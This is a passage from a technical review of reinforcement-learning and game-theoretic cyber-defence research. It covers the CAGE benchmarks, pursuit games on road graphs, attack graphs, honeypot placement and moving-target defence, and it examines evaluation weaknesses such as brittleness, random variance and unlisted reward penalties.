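*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, October 2026) trained attackers against two frozen CAGE 2 defenders, CardiffUni and a version of KEEP. Some attackers also had new abilities. One floods a machine with traffic, which disrupts its service and may distract the defender. The other is a stealthy break-in method that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary method.

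The challenge's own reward gives an attacker little information about its progress towards the server. Potteiger and colleagues therefore designed a second reward using a behaviour tree, a diagram that breaks a task into ordered stages. The attacker earns points for flooding at least three machines, if it has that ability, then for breaking into the middle zone, reaching the critical server and repeatedly disrupting it. They trained four attackers for each combination and kept the most successful one. The table shows the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the critical server, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

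| New abilities | CardiffUni, original reward | CardiffUni, staged reward | KEEP, original reward | KEEP, staged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| Flooding | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Stealth | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

Neither scripted attacker, B-line or Meander, ever disrupted the server that CardiffUni was guarding. The attacker in the first row had no new abilities and operated on the original network. Only its policy was different, yet it disrupted the server for about two thirds of the episode. CardiffUni's excellent scores against the scripted attackers did not reveal this weakness.

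KEEP withstood the attackers without new abilities, but training may have missed a good attack. When flooding was available, training with the original reward also produced an attacker that never succeeded against KEEP, but training with the staged reward produced one that succeeded 43% of the time.

Potteiger and colleagues then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two scripts. They left out CardiffUni because its rule for choosing between two policies doesn't suit this kind of training. The table gives KEEP's average scores.

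| New abilities | Learned attacker, before retraining | Learned attacker, after | B-line, after | Meander, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| Stealth | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

A defender may score low against a new attacker because it is brittle, meaning that its policy suits only the opponents it trained against, or because the new attacker is harder for any defender to stop. Retraining the defender helps to tell these causes apart. When the attacker had both new abilities, retraining recovered 854 of the 894 points KEEP had been losing, which shows that a good defence existed but KEEP had not learned it.

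Before retraining to prepare for the new attackers, KEEP scored −14.9 against B-line and −16.8 against Meander. Every retrained version did slightly worse against both.

The scores after retraining cover only the attackers KEEP had just trained against. Each side has responded to the other once, which is just the start of iterated best response, a process that can cycle forever. Training a new attacker against the retrained KEEP would show whether the defence had become stronger in general or only swapped one weakness for another.

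Concern about overfitting to particular opponents and networks predates this study. According to Potteiger and colleagues, Wolk and colleagues found in 2022 that small changes, such as reordering the machines, could greatly weaken a trained defender. In the same year, Kunz and colleagues extended Microsoft's CyberBattleSim simulator so that both sides could learn, and the trained defenders greatly reduced the attackers' progress. In studies from 2024 and 2025, a defender switched between policies when the attacker's behaviour changed, although each attacker it faced used a fixed strategy.

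### A harsher script in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 is a larger test in which a team of five agents defends a company network, and each agent sees only part of the network. An episode lasts 500 steps. The defenders lose points when the attacker interrupts users' work, makes services unavailable or completes a disruptive action. The standard attacker chooses its next action on a machine at random, using a table of probabilities that depend on how much control it already has there.

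KEEP and H-MARL both lose about six times as many points against the harsher attacker script of Rice and colleagues as against the standard one. KEEP's average score falls from −187 to −1,116. For comparison, a team that does nothing against the standard attacker scores about −6,593.

The script differs from the standard one in two ways. First, it moves faster and turns to disruption sooner. For example, it tries to break into a machine it has scanned with probability 0.80 instead of 0.50, and once it fully controls a machine, it spends much less time looking for others. Second, it gives priority to machines it already controls, putting 64% of the weight on them when it chooses where to act next. Rice and colleagues varied the second feature while keeping the first.

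| Attacker | KEEP's average score |
|---|---|
| Standard script | −187 |
| Faster attack, next machine chosen at random | −317 |
| Faster attack, 4% of the weight on controlled machines | −325 |
| 16% | −539 |
| 32% | −773 |
| 48% | −928 |
| 64% (the full harsher script) | −1,116 |

The faster attack accounts for about 129 of the 928 points that KEEP loses, and returning to controlled machines accounts for the other 799. Each successful intrusion loses the defender more points when the attacker keeps going back to do more damage, so a defender could respond to intrusions as well as before and still lose many more points. But a defender trained for this attacker might learn to recover the controlled machines first, so some of the loss could reflect brittleness.

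To separate the effect of the harder task from KEEP's brittleness, researchers would need to train a new defender thoroughly against the harsher attacker, letting it see only what KEEP sees. The new defender's score would estimate how hard the task is, and the gap between its score and KEEP's would estimate KEEP's brittleness. For example, the harder task would explain most of KEEP's drop if the new defender scored −1,000, but brittleness would explain most of it if the new defender scored −250.

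Rice and colleagues came close to this comparison by continuing KEEP's training against the harsher attacker. The average gains in three runs were 26, 72 and 109 points. This procedure doesn't reliably find the best defence, since it made KEEP worse in two of three runs against the 32% version of the attacker. Taken alone, though, the gains suggest that the task is much harder.

A hand-written rule that is told exactly which machines the attacker holds, and restores them, scores −275 against the full harsher script. The network can therefore be defended, at least when the defender knows where the attacker is. KEEP has to infer this from unreliable alerts, and nobody has measured how much of the remaining 841-point gap comes from missing information and how much from a poor policy.

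An unfamiliar attacker isn't necessarily a problem. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight other scripts. It averaged between −99 and −166 against seven of them, which was better than its score against the standard script, and its score dropped only to −206 against the eighth.

Those eight scripts come from *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), which also trains an attacker against frozen CAGE 4 defenders. One language model reads a summary of earlier attacks and proposes a strategy, and a second writes it as a program. The program's result against the defender is the training signal for the first model. Across four defenders, the trained attacker worsened scores by 628% on average relative to the standard script. It learned to avoid decoys, which suggests that it was exploiting how these defences work as well as doing more damage. As with the harsher script, the percentage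 alone doesn't show whether scores worsened because the defences were brittle or because the task was harder.

### What else affects a CAGE 4 score

KEEP assigns a probability to each available action and draws one at random. The evaluation program fixes the random seed for the network but not for these draws. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 scenarios against the standard attacker. They found that KEEP's draws and their consequences accounted for 88.9% of the variance in episode scores, and differences between the scenarios accounted for the rest.

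An average over 100 episodes therefore has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so a drop of 928 points is far too large to be due to chance. The top two entries in the CAGE 4 competition were 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, their ranking could be due to chance.

Retraining adds more variation. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in the training program, then trained KEEP from scratch with three seeds. The final averages were −190, −219 and −317.

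KEEP's randomness also helps it for reasons unrelated to game theory. When Rice and colleagues made it always take its most probable action, its average score fell from −187 to −552. The standard attacker doesn't learn from the defender's behaviour, so unpredictability can't explain the difference. The deterministic version may, for example, keep repeating an action that isn't working. Researchers comparing randomised and deterministic defences on this benchmark could easily mistake such an effect for the advantage of a mixed strategy.

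The simulator also deducts one point each time a defender orders a machine to be restored, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables omit. These penalties make up 41.4% of KEEP's loss against the standard attacker and 27.3% of H-MARL's. H-MARL leads KEEP by 50.9 points, and 40.3 of them come from ordering fewer restores. Against the harsher attacker, the penalties make up only 6.6% of KEEP's loss and 4.9% of H-MARL's.

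The simulator deducts the point even when an order has no effect. A restore takes five steps, and an agent ignores any new order while it is busy. KEEP and H-MARL both avoid this penalty by checking whether an agent is free. When Rice and colleagues switched off H-MARL's check, H-MARL lost a further 146 points per episode, although it carried out the same actions.

Hand-written rules are especially likely to lose points for orders sent while agents are busy. Rice and colleagues tested a rule that restores any machine the attacker holds and otherwise follows KEEP. It scored −520 when it sent orders at every step and −193 when it waited for agents to become free, although the actions carried out on the network were identical in all 100 episodes. Compared with KEEP's −187, the rule looks very poor on the first score and about as good on the second. A comparison between a learned policy and a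 fixed heuristic on CAGE 4 therefore needs to report how many restores each one ordered.

### How common such problems are

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. They defined 11 methodological pitfalls in modelling, training, evaluation and deployment, and two reviewers checked each paper for all 11. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. The most common pitfall, "policy convergence", appeared in 71.2% of the papers, and the least common in 28.8%.

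Some of the pitfalls concern how the task is defined. Of the 66 papers, 39 omitted or did not clearly describe at least part of the states, actions, rewards or rules for how the network changes. Another 23 had errors in the model, ranging from minor to serious. McFadden and colleagues give the example of a reward that leads a defender to lock every account, a policy that scores well but would be useless to an organisation. The unlisted penalty for restoring in CAGE 4 is a milder case of a reward that users of the benchmark can easily misread.

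Masukawa and colleagues cite the review as evidence that using a fixed attacker is among the field's most common evaluation faults. The review is weaker evidence about equilibrium methods, because only seven of its papers concern autonomous network defence and it excludes both multi-agent reinforcement learning and purely game-theoretic work. Its averages therefore don't show whether studies that train both sides, including those that try equilibrium methods in CybORG, have fewer of these faults.

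## Experiments where the attacker chooses a path through a graph

In path games, researchers can compare trained defenders with fixed rules more directly, because they can test both against an attacker that responds to the defense. On a small graph, they can check every route the attacker might take. Trained defenders have usually beaten fixed rules in these tests, but the margin depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for a good attack.

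### Finding the worst route

In the road game of Xue and colleagues, the attacker sees where the defender's units start but not how they move afterwards, so it can do just as well by choosing its whole route in advance. The worst case for a trained defender is therefore a single fixed route, the one against which it performs worst.

To find the defender's worst case, researchers list every route that reaches a target in time, simulate many runs on each, and take the lowest average score. With too few runs, chance makes some routes look more dangerous than they are, so this estimate tends to be slightly too pessimistic.

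The number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the graph. *GraphChase* (Zhuang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which presents a platform for comparing methods on road networks, reports that listing all the routes takes too long on grids larger than about 20 × 20. On a 30 × 30 grid, the computer was still listing routes after two days.

On larger graphs, researchers usually train a new attacker against the finished defender, which tends to overstate the defender's worst-case score. GraphChase instead picks several random routes to each exit, averages the defender's score over them, and reports the lowest average for any exit. This can miss a dangerous route. If ten routes lead to the only exit and the defender always stops the attacker on nine of them but never on the tenth, the true worst case is 0, but the sampled score is about 0.9.

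### NSG-NFSP

In 2021, Xue and colleagues adapted neural fictitious self-play to road networks in a method called NSG-NFSP. It had to handle legal moves that change at every junction. A standard neural network has one output per action, but four units have too many joint positions for that. Numbering only the legal moves would require fewer outputs, but "move 3" would then mean a different road at each junction, which makes it hard for the network to learn.

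NSG-NFSP instead gives the network a situation and one legal joint move, gets back a single score, and repeats this for every legal move. One part of the network summarises the attacker's route so far and the units' positions, another summarises the proposed move, and a third combines the two summaries. The score estimates the move's value in the best-response network, while in the average-strategy network the scores determine the probability of each legal move. In tests against an attacker that moved at random, this design did much better than numbered outputs.

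The main tests used two real road networks and a 15 × 15 grid with randomly missing roads. The defender controlled four units and could see the attacker's current position. The table shows how often each defender stopped an attacker trained against it.

| Graph | Time steps | NSG-NFSP, reported result | NSG-NFSP, end of training | Uniform rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 grid | 70 | 17.7% | 5.7% | 7.3% |
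| 15 × 15 grid | 90 | 12.1% | 6.6% | 7.2% |
| 15 × 15 grid | 300 | 8.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Singapore, 372 nodes | 30 | 12.3% | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Singapore, 372 nodes | 300 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.6% |
| Manhattan, 704 nodes | 300 | 43.5% | not given | 3.9% |

The greedy rule scored 0% every time. An exact method, IGRS++, ran out of memory because it has to list the attack routes.

For the grid and Singapore, Xue and colleagues tested the defender after every million training games, up to five million, and reported the best of the five results. This choice favours any defender whose test attacker happened to train badly. On the grid, the final defender scored lower than the uniform rule at all three time limits, although the difference was clear only at 300 steps. The trained defender's advantage is more convincing in Singapore, where the final defender stopped the attacker about 3 times as often as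 the uniform rule with 30 time steps and 13 times as often with 300.

### NSGZero

Scoring every legal joint move becomes impractical as the number of units grows. If each unit has four possible moves, four units have 256 joint moves and eight have 65,536. *NSGZero* (Xue, An and Yeo, 2022) gives each unit its own policy, so eight units need only 32 scores.

The units plan by tree search, like the CAGE 2 defender described earlier. One neural network predicts the attacker's next move, a second estimates the defender's chance of winning from a new situation, and a third suggests promising moves. In each simulation, every unit picks the move a with the highest value of

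Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, P(a) is the probability the third network gives it, n(a) is the number of times the unit has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and C controls how much the unit explores. After the last simulation, each unit draws its real move at random, favouring the moves it tried most often.

Because the units draw separately, they can't fully coordinate their random choices within a step. For example, two units guarding three exits can cover each exit two thirds of the time if they draw a pair of exits together, but can guarantee each exit at most about 62% coverage if they draw separately.

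On two small grids where the researchers could list every route, NSGZero's worst-case scores were about 88% and 95% after 100,000 training games, while NSG-NFSP reached 54% and 48% after a million. The larger tests used 30 time steps, and the researchers took the lowest score against any of the shortest routes or a trained attacker.

| Map and number of units | NSGZero | NSG-NFSP | Uniform rule |
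|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, 3 units | 16.7% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Manhattan, 6 units | 36.6% | too many joint moves | 10.2% |
| Singapore, 4 units | 18.1% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Singapore, 8 units | 41.4% | too many joint moves | 25.9% |

Both learned methods had 100,000 training games in these experiments, one fiftieth of what NSG-NFSP had in its original tests. The comparison therefore shows that NSGZero learns from less data, but not that it would stay ahead with longer training. Extra units also helped the uniform rule. In Singapore, the rule achieved 13% of NSGZero's score with four units and 63% with eight, although the larger game also had more targets.

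### Newer methods and repeated tests

Two later methods build on PSRO. Pretrained PSRO first trains the defender against many attackers, so each new best response has a better starting point. Grasper also uses a description of the graph to generate a policy for the defender. Zhuang and colleagues tested both, along with the two older methods, on six maps. The scores use their sampled measure, so the true worst-case scores may be lower.

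| Map | Nodes | Time steps | Grasper | Pretrained PSRO | NSGZero | NSG-NFSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney Opera House | 65 | 7 | 99.6% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 85.4% |
| Mumbai | 71 | 8 | 99.2% | 92.7% | 99.8% | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 158 | 12 | 99.7% | 92.5% | 99.8% | 80.0% |
| Scotland Yard (board game) | 200 | 9 | 98.8% | 15.7% | 99.8% | 55.3% |
| Times Square | 242 | 16 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
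| Manhattan | 620 | 13 | 59.0% | 13.1% | 0.6% | 41.1% |

No method is best on every map. NSGZero is nearly perfect on four maps but almost useless on Manhattan, where NSG-NFSP does much better. The Times Square scores are hard to interpret without the exact value of each game, because they could mean either that all four defenders are poor or that no defender could win.

The trained defenders also performed much worse when the game changed. On a 7 × 7 grid where a perfect defender would always win, Pretrained PSRO scored 99.6% with the four time steps used in training and 7.7% with eight. In a separate test, its score fell from 98.3% to 11.1% when the roads had random travel times. Some of these drops may have occurred because the task was harder, since more time gives the attacker more routes. Zhuang and colleagues don't report the best possible score in the changed games.

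On a map of Mumbai with real travel times, a hand-written defender sent each unit to the most threatened exit it could reach fastest. It caught two hand-written attackers every time, but caught an attacker trained by reinforcement learning only 2.9% of the time. A defender trained by the same method, without PSRO, did no better than this fixed rule, catching the trained attacker 2.0% of the time and the hand-written ones at most 0.1% of the time. On the version of the map without travel times, Pretrained PSRO's defender caught a trained attacker 94.0% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the defender trained without PSRO.

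Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Policy Generalization*, trained a single policy to work on many maps. In their main game, two pursuers chase an evader on a graph without exits and win when at least one of them is next to the evader. Both sides see everything. An exact algorithm starts from positions where the pursuers have won and works backwards to find those from which they can force a win in one step, two steps and so on. This gives optimal strategies for both sides on each training graph. The policy then learns to pursue the optimal evader, and an extra training term rewards it for choosing the optimal pursuers' moves.

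Lu and colleagues then tested the policy on ten new maps against the optimal evader. It won 85% of the time on average, compared with 27% for a rule that always takes the shortest path towards the evader. The learned policy's lowest win rate on any map was 60%, and the rule's was 2%. The exact strategy always won, but it has to be recomputed whenever the map changes, whereas the learned policy needs only a new table of distances.

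The chasing rule does poorly because it does not account for where the evader could go next or how the two pursuers could trap the evader together. A lack of randomness can't explain the poor results, since the optimal strategies in this game are deterministic.

### Attack graphs

In an attack-graph game, the nodes are security conditions, such as control of an account, and the edges are exploits. The attacker can activate several nodes at once instead of following a single path. Some nodes need only one successful exploit, while others become available only when all the nodes leading to them are active.

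Wang and Wellman tested a game with 100 nodes, six of them goals. At each step, the attacker chooses any set of available exploits while the defender chooses any set of nodes to protect, which gives the defender 2¹⁰⁰ options. Protecting a node deactivates it, even if the attacker is targeting it at the same time. The attacker sees which nodes are active, while the defender sees only unreliable alerts.

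The defender loses 7 to 10 points per step for each active goal and 2 to 4 for each node it protects. If it followed a fixed rule of always protecting all six goals, it would lose 12 to 24 points per step, whatever the attacker did. If it left all six active, it would lose 42 to 60. An equilibrium strategy might save points by waiting for alerts, but the experiment did not include the fixed rule for comparison.

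Its purpose was to compare ways of choosing the opponent mixture in PSRO. Wang and Wellman's early-stopping method, mentioned earlier, starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly adjusts them using replicator dynamics:

change in p(s) = step size × p(s) × [payoff of s − average payoff]

Strategies that earn more than average become more likely. The calculation stops once the mixture's *regret*, the total that both players could gain by switching strategies, falls below a chosen limit. The next policy therefore trains against a broader mixture than the exact equilibrium.

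An artificial game from the same paper shows how this can save time. Each player has 1,000 strategies, and the exact method has reached strategy 2. The best response to strategy 2 is strategy 3, which earns 0.200, while strategy 1,000 earns 0.199. The exact method therefore adds strategy 3 and continues step by step. Against an even mixture of strategies 1 and 2, strategy 1,000 earns 0.102 and strategy 3 earns 0.100, so the broader mixture leads straight to strategy 1,000, the equilibrium of the full game.

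On the attack graph, early stopping reduced regret faster than double oracle or fictitious play, and its results varied less between runs. Wang and Wellman had trained 125 policies in advance, and each method chose its best responses from that pool. Using a shared pool isolates the effect of the opponent mixture, but the measured regret doesn't account for attacks or defences outside the pool. Even with exact best responses, early stopping is guaranteed only to find a solution whose regret is below the chosen limit, whereas double oracle eventually finds an exact equilibrium.

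*Mitigating Cascading Effects in Large Adversarial Graph Environments* (Cunningham and Tucker, 2024) compares a learned defence with heuristics in a game where each side picks two nodes and failures spread from those the attacker disables. The heuristic opponent mixed uniform random choice with a ranking of the most important nodes. The learned strategies were 95% less exploitable on graphs of 25 nodes, but only 10% less on 100 nodes and 13% less on 1,000. These figures are estimates because they come from trained attackers and defenders.

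### Placing honeypots as the network changes

When a device leaves a mobile network, the old honeypot placement may no longer make sense. In *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could predict the new equilibrium so that the defender would not have to solve the game again.

In this zero-sum game, the defender places one honeypot on an edge and the attacker picks a route. For each node on the route, the defender gains 10 times the node's value if the honeypot is on the edge leading into it, and otherwise loses 5 times its value. The defender also loses 2 for placing the honeypot and gains a little from the attacker's costs.

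In one example, a node has just left the network. Both remaining routes pass through a middle node worth 30, then split towards targets A and B, each worth 100. The attacker's costs add 9 points, which gives the following payoffs for the defender:

| Honeypot placement | Attacker heads for A | Attacker heads for B |
|---|---|---|
| Edge into the middle node | −193 | −193 |
| Edge into A | 857 | −643 |
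| Edge into B | −643 | 857 |

In equilibrium, the defender places the honeypot on the edges into A and B half the time each, for an average payoff of 107. The paper lists probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, which would guarantee only −118. A honeypot on the shared edge would detect every attack, but it scores worse because the attacker in this model continues to the target after being detected. A defender who could respond to the first alert might well prefer the shared edge.

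Sayed and colleagues generated networks of 8 to 25 nodes, removed one node at a time, and solved each resulting game by linear programming. They further trained (fine-tuned) six language models on 1,047 of the solutions. Each model received the graph, the possible placements and routes, and the payoffs, and output a probability for each placement. The table shows results on 1,524 test cases. The gap is how much more an optimal attacker gains against the model's strategy than at equilibrium, so lower is better.

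| Method | Average gap | Gap if the lost node was on an attack route | Gap if it was not | Valid outputs | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 9 | 7 | 11 | 100% | 0.1 |
| Best fine-tuned model (Mistral 7B) | 217 | 433 | 91 | 72% | 2.8 |
| Uniform placement | 480 | 451 | 497 | 100% | under 0.001 |
| Best model without fine-tuning (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) | 511 | 531 | 499 | 57% | 1.3 |
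| Honeypot on central edges | 636 | 563 | 679 | 100% | under 0.001 |

The language models saved no time, and the best fine-tuned one took 28 times as long as solving the game again and chose much worse placements. Sayed and colleagues argue that the models would become the faster option on larger networks, because the number of possible placements grows rapidly with the number of honeypots. But their calculation assumes a model that takes only the graph as input and outputs only the placements it would use. The models they tested also needed the full list of placements, routes and payoffs, which someone has to compute first.

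Fine-tuning helped mainly when the lost node was not on any attack route. Losing such a node leaves the routes unchanged, so the old solution still works. The training and test cases came from the same graphs, so that solution may already have appeared in the training data. When the routes changed and the defender needed a new solution, the model's gap was only 4% smaller than uniform placement's.

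More than a quarter of the best fine-tuned model's outputs were also not valid probability distributions. The tests covered only small or low-cost models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. A model that can run code could call the solver instead.

### What carries over to computer networks

In the road games, the defender knows the attacker's exact position at every step, which a security team rarely does. NSG-NFSP and NSGZero both use this information. Suppose an attacker chooses among three equally valuable exits. A unit that can reach any exit before the attacker will stop every attack if it sees the choice, but only a third if it has to guess. An intruder in a computer network may remain undetected for weeks, and alerts may be false. Zhuang and colleagues' platform can simulate games where neither side sees the other, and Lu and colleagues name hidden information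 as a limitation of their own work.

The road games also hide the units' movements from the attacker, whereas intruders on a computer network can often probe for defences and change their plans. Listing only fixed routes would then underestimate the danger, because the best attack might depend on what the intruder finds along the way.

Physical distance matters less on a computer network because an administrator can often isolate any machine directly, while a police unit has to drive to the next junction. The main constraint is that isolating a machine disrupts normal work, and the road games don't model this disruption. The road games also end when a unit catches the attacker, whereas an intruder who loses one machine may still control others.

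The scores in these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how well a trained defender would protect a company network. Some of the methods transfer more easily. Scoring only the legal actions helps wherever the available actions change, and researchers can list every attack route on a small network if the intruder can't observe the defence. The attack-graph game is closer to intrusion detection because its defender relies on noisy alerts and its attacker can hold many nodes.

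Honeypot placement transfers most directly, since the defender can choose positions before an attack without tracking the attacker. It still needs an accurate network map and sensible payoffs. Given those, an exact solver can find the placement in about a tenth of a second on networks of up to 25 nodes, so they don't need a learned policy.

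## Experiments where the players choose when to act

In a timing game, players mainly choose when to act and have no route to choose or block. These games are small enough for researchers to play every hand-written rule against every other, then include the same rules in double oracle's starting pool. This makes them one of the most direct tests of what equilibrium training adds to fixed heuristics.

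### Moving-target defence

Intruders usually study a system before they attack it. In *moving-target defence*, the defender keeps changing the system so that what they learned becomes outdated. The defender might switch to different software or *reimage* a server (wipe it and install a clean copy). Each change also interrupts service, so the defender has to decide how often to make one.

Prakash and Wellman (2015), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis for Moving Target Defense*, introduced a game about this decision. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, adopted it with ten servers. At each step, the attacker may probe one server and the defender may reimage one. A probe takes over the server with probability

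1 − exp(−α(ρ + 1))

where ρ is the number of earlier probes since the last reimaging and α is 0.05. The first probe succeeds 5% of the time and the eighth 33%. An attacker who keeps probing the same server has a 53% chance of holding it after five probes and 75% after seven. Reimaging returns the server to the defender and resets ρ to zero, but takes the server offline for seven steps.

The defender sees the probes but not whether they succeeded. The attacker knows which servers it holds, but if the defender reimages a server the attacker doesn't hold, the attacker finds out only by probing it again.

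In the main experiments, the attacker wants servers to be either offline or under its control, and the defender wants them working and under its own. If x is the share of servers in the condition a player wants, that player earns

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(x − 0.2)))

at each step, and the attacker pays 0.2 whenever it probes. The curve is steepest at x = 0.2, so the first few servers matter most. On a scale where payoffs are multiplied by 100, a defender with all ten servers working earns 98.2, and one with only five still earns 81.8.

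### The hand-written rules

Prakash and Wellman proposed several heuristics for each side. The attacker's are:

- *Uniform*: probe a random server that the defender controls.
- *Most-probed*: probe whichever of those servers has received the most probes since its last reimaging.
- *Threshold*: do the same, but only while holding fewer than half the servers.

The defender's are:

- *Uniform*: reimage a random working server every four steps.
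- *Most-probed*: every four steps, reimage the server with the most probes.
- *Threshold*: estimate the chance that the latest probe of each server succeeded. If the expected number of servers still under control falls below eight, reimage the likeliest loss, at most once every four steps.
- *Probe count or period*: reimage a server after more than seven probes, or when no probe has reached it for a set time.

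Either side can also do nothing. The table gives the attacker's payoff first, then the defender's. The last row and column show the mixtures of policies that training produced.

| Attacker | Defender does nothing | Uniform | Most-probed | Threshold | Probe count or period | Learned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 26.9, 98.2 | 46.0, 95.8 | 26.9, 98.2 | 26.9, 98.2 | 26.9, 98.2 | 33.2, 97.5 |
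| Uniform | 79.1, 46.7 | 56.8, 76.2 | 57.1, 75.2 | 71.0, 51.6 | 44.4, 89.5 | 45.9, 88.2 |
| Most-probed | 78.7, 47.7 | 64.6, 67.1 | 42.0, 86.8 | 75.7, 49.6 | 36.6, 93.0 | 45.9, 87.8 |
| Threshold | 63.6, 86.0 | 59.5, 81.3 | 60.4, 80.1 | 65.6, 85.4 | 46.4, 88.8 | 45.9, 87.9 |
| Learned mixture | 62.8, 72.3 | 55.3, 87.1 | 44.6, 91.3 | 58.3, 82.5 | 45.8, 91.3 | 45.2, 92.4 |

The "probe count or period" rule is the best hand-written defence, or ties for best, against every hand-written attacker. The equilibrium among the heuristics therefore needs no mixing. The defender always uses that rule and earns 88.8, while the attacker responds with its threshold rule and earns 46.4.

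The rule does well because it responds when probing stops. A most-probed attacker keeps probing a server until it gains control, so a pause after several probes usually means the server is lost. The threshold defender ignores the pause and considers only the latest probe's chance of success. If the attacker took all ten servers, each on the fifth probe, this defender would estimate that it had lost only two or three. Against the most-probed attacker it earns 49.6, hardly more than a defender that does nothing.

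The uniform defender keeps 1.75 servers offline on average, which raises the attacker's payoff from 26.9 to 46.0 without the attacker making any probes.

### What training added

Eghtesad and colleagues started the double oracle algorithm with all these heuristics in the pool and trained new best responses by deep Q-learning. For each server, the learned defender receives the number of probes, whether the server is online, and the time since the last probe and the last reimaging. These two times let the defender respond to a period without probes without storing a long history.

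The later conference paper, *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense*, reports that the process converged after about four trainings per side, each lasting roughly an hour and a half. Over repeated runs, the final equilibrium gave the defender an average of 88.9 (standard deviation 1.0) and the attacker 47.8 (standard deviation 1.8). The defender's average gain over the heuristic equilibrium is only 0.1 points. The learned pair in the table gives the defender 92.4, a gain of 3.6, but 92.4 is well above the average over repeated runs.

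These figures understate the benefit, because the heuristic defender earned its 88.8 against a weaker attacker. The first attacker that the researchers trained against it earned about 67, compared with 46.4 for the best hand-written attacker. The first defender they trained in response earned about 88, roughly what the heuristic had seemed to provide. By the end, further training found no attacker that earned more than the equilibrium payoff of about 48, so the learned defence lowered the payoff of the best attack found by about 19 points.

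The paper doesn't report what the heuristic defender earned against that first trained attacker. If the share of lost servers stayed steady, the payoff formula implies that the defender earned between 75 and 91, depending on how often the attacker probed, so its loss could have been anywhere from negligible to about 14 points. The heuristic may be weak because reimaging after a fixed number of probes lets the attacker decide when servers go offline, and the attacker benefits from downtime in this game.

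The heuristic still does better than the learned mixture against the three active hand-written attackers, by 0.9 to 5.2 points. The learned mixture loses these points because of the caution described earlier. An organisation that faced only such attackers would be better off with the heuristic.

The table also shows that the learned strategies are not quite an equilibrium, because the attacker earns 45.2 with its learned mixture but 45.9 with any of its three active heuristics. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

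Because the game is general-sum, double oracle might have reached different equilibria from different starting strategies. To test this, the researchers ran it three times, starting with only the do-nothing strategies. The defender earned between 88.9 and 90.2, about the same as before, so training did not need the human rules to reach that level. One wrong assumption about the attacker's probe cost also made little difference. A defender trained for a cost of 0.2 per probe earned 88.2 against an attacker trained with a cost of 0.05, about what it would have earned if trained for the correct cost.

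### FlipIt and PoolFlip

FlipIt, a game in which players covertly seize a shared resource, has no probes or downtime. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) adds an action that checks who holds the resource without seizing it. Each game lasts 100 steps. A player earns 1 point for each step holding the resource, loses 2 points for seizing it and loses 1 point for checking. If both players try to seize it at once, the current holder keeps it.

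This last rule greatly affects how best to play. Suppose the attacker moves every four steps. A defender who retakes the resource one step after each attack holds it for 75 steps and uses 50 points on moves, scoring 25. A defender who moves at the same time as the attacker never loses the resource and scores 50. Cadet and colleagues trained a defender against only this attacker, and it scored 46.5, so it must have learned to match the attacker's timing. A company that resets a password at the moment it is stolen could still lose control.

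The main experiments use five scripted attackers. One moves every four steps, one moves in bursts of three, and one becomes more likely to move the longer it has waited. The other two check every four steps and retake the resource if they have lost it, either immediately or at their next scheduled turn.

Cadet and colleagues compared two ways to train one defender against all five attackers. Their version of iterated best response trains against the attackers one after another. Flip-PSRO, their adaptation of PSRO, trains against a mixture. Its simplest variant weights the attackers equally. Two others give more weight to difficult attackers, based on how often the defender wins. One counts a game as a win if the defender holds the resource for more than 50% of the time, and the other requires more than 70%.

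Against the training attackers, the 50% variant averaged 31.1 points, iterated best response 23.2 and the best hand-written defender 13.8. Specialists, each trained against one attacker, averaged 40.0. Iterated best response trained against the immediate retaker last and scored 23.5 points against it, close to the specialist's 23.7. It trained against the four-step attacker earlier and scored less than half as many points as the specialist against that attacker.

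The researchers then tested the defenders on seven attackers that they had held out of training.

| Held-out attacker | Iterated best response | Flip-PSRO, equal weights | Flip-PSRO, 50% target | Flip-PSRO, 70% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves every 6 steps | −10.4 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 4.2 |
| Moves every 8 steps | 36.8 | 55.1 | 45.9 | 47.2 |
| Longer bursts (six moves) | −19.0 | −11.0 | 4.2 | −12.4 |
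| Rarer bursts (three moves) | 27.9 | 24.0 | 37.2 | 26.7 |
| Checks every 8 steps, retakes at next turn | 43.0 | 37.4 | 49.4 | 46.6 |
| Checks every 6 steps, retakes at once | −10.9 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 4.2 |
| Checks every 8 steps, retakes at once | 32.1 | 55.5 | 30.1 | 24.3 |
| Average | 14.2 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 20.1 |

The often-quoted comparison of 32 with 14 uses the best of the three variants. The 70% target raised the share of time in control during training but did worse than equal weighting on the held-out attackers.

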